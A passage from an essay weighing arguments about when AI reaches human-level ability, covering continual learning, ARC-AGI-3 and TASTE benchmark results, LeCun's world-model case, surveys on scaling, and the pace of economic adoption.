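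Patel's premise is therefore still largely true, but it is less clear whether developers can add the ability soon. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel that models are measurably worse than people at reliably telling whether they have done something well, and at learning from each attempt. Both abilities were improving, so he saw the gap as a difference of degree. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence, but in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He has co-founded a company to cure it, so he has a stake in being right. Google Research's *The sleep framework* proposes another method for retaining knowledge.

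Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a 50% chance of human-like continual learning by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up AI research. Patel found it implausible that a machine without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build one that has it. That objection is weaker now because models that couldn't learn on the job answered hundreds of open mathematical questions in 2026, which suggests that a system can make discoveries without this ability.

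The same results show that AI could get much further without continual learning, at least in mathematics. Developers can also work around its absence by training a new model every few months, which benefits every user. Patel replies that much of a job consists of details that nobody would put into a training run. A biologist told him that her work involved judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. But each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and building a training programme for every small task in every laboratory would not be worthwhile. This is a good reason to think that replacing most office workers requires continual learning, or something close to it.

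### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation, designs tests of how well AI copes with unfamiliar problems. Its *Leaderboard* explains that the first two tests measured passive reasoning, while the third, ARC-AGI-3, requires an agent to adapt as it goes. The agent enters a small interactive game without being told the rules or the goal (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the leading models scored under 1%.

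| Date | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | Leading models | Under 1% | No result |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, higher than either Astra model, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

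The two setups differ in their harness, the software that passes information to a model, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The standard harness lets a model choose which notes to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) credits the other harness for the near-perfect result. That harness added 37 points, but the model had already scored 62.7% with the standard one, less than six months after its predecessors scored almost nothing.

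The scoring rule also made the March models look further behind than they were. ARC Prize divides the number of actions a person needs by the number the machine needs, and squares the result. A model that needs ten times as many actions as a person to solve a level scores 1%, and one that needs twice as many scores 25%. A model can therefore score near zero either because it uses many more actions than a person or because it can't play at all.

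Someone who concluded in March that models were years from learning new things quickly would have been wrong by September. The later scores are good evidence that models can work out the rules of a small, unfamiliar game about as efficiently as people. They are much weaker evidence about whether models can do people's jobs, because a game has fixed rules and responds to every move, while an employee may wait months to find out whether a decision was good. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called success on the test impressive but no proof of human-level AI, and expected many failures on open-ended work.

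### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta for years, thinks language models lack a world model, an internal model that predicts how actions will change the world. A person, for example, can imagine a glass tipping over before touching it and choose a gentler push. LeCun argues that text describes too little of the physical world for a machine to learn a world model from it. At Davos in January 2025, he predicted that within five years nobody sensible would use language models as the central part of an AI system. He left Meta at the end of that year to start a company that develops world models.

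He also argued mathematically that if a model has a constant chance e of making a fatal mistake at each token, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. This assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, but models now notice and correct many of their errors. A proof checker also rejects any step that doesn't follow, which is how a proof of 17 million lines can be correct.

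In a January 2022 interview, LeCun said that a model trained on text, however large, would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. About a year later, language models were correctly answering questions about such situations. Like the designers of the Winograd challenge, LeCun had underestimated how much machines could learn from text.

According to ARC Prize, Astra wrote itself compact symbolic descriptions of each game it played, noting the state of the level and what each control did. Marcus, who has campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, found this "extraordinarily vindicating", though he added that nobody outside OpenAI knew how the system worked or how robust the ability was. The result supports his view that symbolic world models are useful, but it counts against the claim that systems built around language models can't have them.

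A grid of coloured squares is still far simpler than a kitchen, and LeCun's case is stronger for robots. He proposes training a network on video to predict a compressed description of what happens next, so that it doesn't have to predict details such as the movement of every leaf. In 2025 Meta trained such a network on more than a million hours of video, then on 62 hours of robot recordings. Robots controlled by it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere in 65 to 80% of attempts. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes newer work by Ying Wang, LeCun and others on a world model that adjusts during planning, for example when an object is lighter than expected.

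Nearly two of LeCun's five years have passed, but language models have become more central to AI. His prediction could still come true by January 2030. All three of his claims remain plausible for robots, but AI systems have done outstanding work in mathematics and software without the kind of world model he has in mind.

### Whether scaling is enough

In March 2025 the AAAI, whose Fellows had answered Etzioni's question nine years earlier, published a report on the future of AI research. It included a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. Of those who answered its question about human-level AI, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it.

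The researchers may well be right, but the result is weak evidence about timing. A researcher who expected one new idea in 2026 and human-level AI in 2028 would have given the same answer as one who expected human-level AI in 2100. Developers have also never relied on scaling alone. The faster progress since 2024, for example, came with a new training method. It isn't clear whether that method counts as a "current approach" or as one of the new ideas the researchers thought AI needed.

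Researchers' forecasts are also unstable. Sarma and colleagues report that in a large 2023 survey, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before.

A sceptic on an online forum made a much bolder claim in October 2025, putting the chance of human-level AI by 2032 below 0.1%. The sceptic argued that language models were bad at acting as agents and would not improve rapidly, because there was no Web-sized record of such work for them to learn from. The sceptic also said that they had made no scientific discoveries, and suggested testing them on a video game they had never seen.

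All three points became much weaker within 14 months. Models have proved new theorems, and Astra mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Agents also improved fast. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) recounts that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called them "slop" that same October and reversed his view two months later. Anthropic reported that Claude was writing 80% of the company's code by the summer.

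Some of this evidence does not count against the essay's forecast, because the essay requires human-level AI to learn from as few examples as a person does. A machine that did every job well but needed more practice than a person would not qualify. Progress toward the essay's goal needs human-like learning only because the definition includes it.

### TASTE: choosing good research

Some abilities have barely improved. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) designed *TASTE* to test whether models can recognise promising research. Models pick the better of two AI safety research proposals, and the test compares their choices with experts' judgements. On 92 pairs, the best model in August agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Wang (2026) repeated the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near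 chance, and one scored below it.

With only 92 pairs, these scores are imprecise. A score of 60% means about 55 correct answers, and someone guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. Because several models were tested, much of the best one's small lead over guessing could be luck. The lower scores in November could also be due to chance, so they don't show that models got worse. But chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the best model's 60% and people's 77%.

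GPT-6.2 Astra failed here in November, the same month it scored 100% on the adapted ARC-AGI-3, so whatever improved its play did not improve its judgement of research. One likely reason is that good training examples of research judgement are scarce. A game shows at once whether a move worked, but it can take years to find out whether a research proposal was a good idea, and experts often disagree even then.

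The result doesn't show how long models will lack this skill, though. Three months without improvement is a short time, and few developers had a reason to work on it. Research can also speed up a great deal while models have poor taste, because people can choose the questions and leave the rest to AI, as Alpöge did with the Riemann hypothesis. But AI that runs a research programme by itself would need better judgement than TASTE has found so far.

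### Is adoption the slow part?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, but their argument doesn't rely on a missing ability. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate inventing a method from building products with it, deciding to use those products, and reorganising work around them. Electric power took nearly 40 years to make factories much more productive because owners had to redesign the buildings first. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI.

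"AI as Normal Technology" gives little weight to the number of people who try chatbots. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Companies are also cautious about using AI where mistakes are dangerous, which fits the slow spread of driverless taxis.

Patel called this kind of explanation "cope" in December 2025. He argued that skilled immigrants fit into an economy quickly, and that an AI with the same abilities would fit in even faster because it could read all of a company's messages in minutes. He said companies would pay trillions of dollars for such workers, and estimated AI companies' revenue at about a ten-thousandth of that.

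The gap is smaller now. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in roughly $100 billion a year. If the world's knowledge workers earn $30 trillion, that is about 0.3% of their pay. Patel expected the industry's revenue to reach hundreds of billions by 2030, and at this rate it will do so early. By his reasoning, this growth means models have become much more useful, though they still can't do most of what office workers do. The speed of the growth is also some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, although a company can buy a lot of AI without reorganising its work.

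Slow adoption and missing ability can look the same, so it helps to examine tasks that don't require anyone to reorganise anything. In August the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) published scores for ten forecasts made in January. The forecasts covered five subjects, each with an easier task given an 80% chance of being done by the end of 2026 and a harder one given a 20% chance.

| Subject | Easier task | By August | Harder task | By August |
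| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party | Unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Film | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a short film fit for a festival | Not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent story game | Not done |
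| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

Couples could use an AI wedding planner without having to reorganize anything, as a factory might, and would happily hand over the work. A company that could offer this service would have plenty of customers, so the absence of AI wedding planners suggests that AI still lacks some ability, probably reliability and judgement. Wiblin describes experiments that test this more directly, including a real café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He considers the gap between such messy work and clean, well-defined tasks one of the biggest open questions in forecasting.

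Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about hospitals and other places where mistakes have serious consequences. But their argument is about how fast AI changes the economy, so a person can accept all of it and still expect human-level AI by 2030.

### Past surprises and future ones

Sceptics often object that earlier surprises don't guarantee new ones. AI may have passed the old tests because they happened to suit training on text and on tasks with checkable answers, and the abilities still missing could be the hard ones. Optimists have been surprised too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. More than a year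 later, the figure at Anthropic was 80%.

The usual reply is that sceptics would have made the same objection in 2018. Language models were then the subject of only a few papers, and seven years later they could solve olympiad problems. Developers now have far more computing power, better software and many more researchers, so a new method could spread faster. The forum sceptic answered that a lot of progress in seven years isn't necessarily enough. That is true, but it is a reason for uncertainty and can't support a probability below 0.1%.

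The old arguments contained about two independent links that failed and one, about robot hands, that has held. Laplace's rule, a simple way to estimate a chance from a short record, adds one to the number of failures and two to the total. That gives a rough estimate of (2 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or a 60% chance that the next link of this kind will fail. Counting all six failures as independent would give 7 ÷ 9, or 78%. Either estimate is a reason to doubt a claim that AI needs a particular ability, but not to dismiss it.

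Even when a link in one of these arguments fails, human-level AI may not follow. Patel defends moving the goalposts on these grounds. In 2020 he would have been certain that a model as good as Google's Gemini 3 could automate half of knowledge work, but Gemini 3 couldn't. He concluded that work requires more than he had realised, and he expects to reach the same conclusion again in 2030. That is reasonable, but it should make him less sure that continual learning is the ability that matters most. Planned Obsolescence is similarly careful. It found that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than forecast, but did not automatically raise its odds of more extreme events, partly because tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI.

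### Which arguments resemble the old ones

The claim that scaling won't be enough most resembles the arguments that failed. It rules out only one route when developers are pursuing several, and the AAAI survey gives no date by which anyone could prove it wrong. The forum essay did name things that models couldn't do, but it treated those failures as strong evidence and didn't address how often a machine would fail in the same way shortly before succeeding.

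LeCun's argument about what machines can learn from text resembles the claims about common sense, and parts of it have already proved wrong. His doubts about robots are closer to Brooks's successful forecasts about hands, because learning from a robot's mistakes in the real world is slow and expensive.

Patel's argument is better than most earlier ones because he named tasks and dates, and later tests confirmed the weakness in AI that he had noticed through his own work. The main problem with his argument is that continual learning is largely a software problem. Developers can try many solutions quickly and have a strong financial reason to, whereas makers of robot hands also have to wait for better materials and machinery. So 2032 is a reasonable guess for human-like learning, but his argument is a poor basis for confidence that it will take decades.

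The TASTE results most resemble the robot-hand case, because both involve few good examples to learn from, slow feedback, and no improvement in newer models. The results cover only 92 questions and three months, so a larger test repeated over the next two years would be much more informative. Patel's forecast about taxes is for 2028, and a small business can check it then by giving an AI its receipts.
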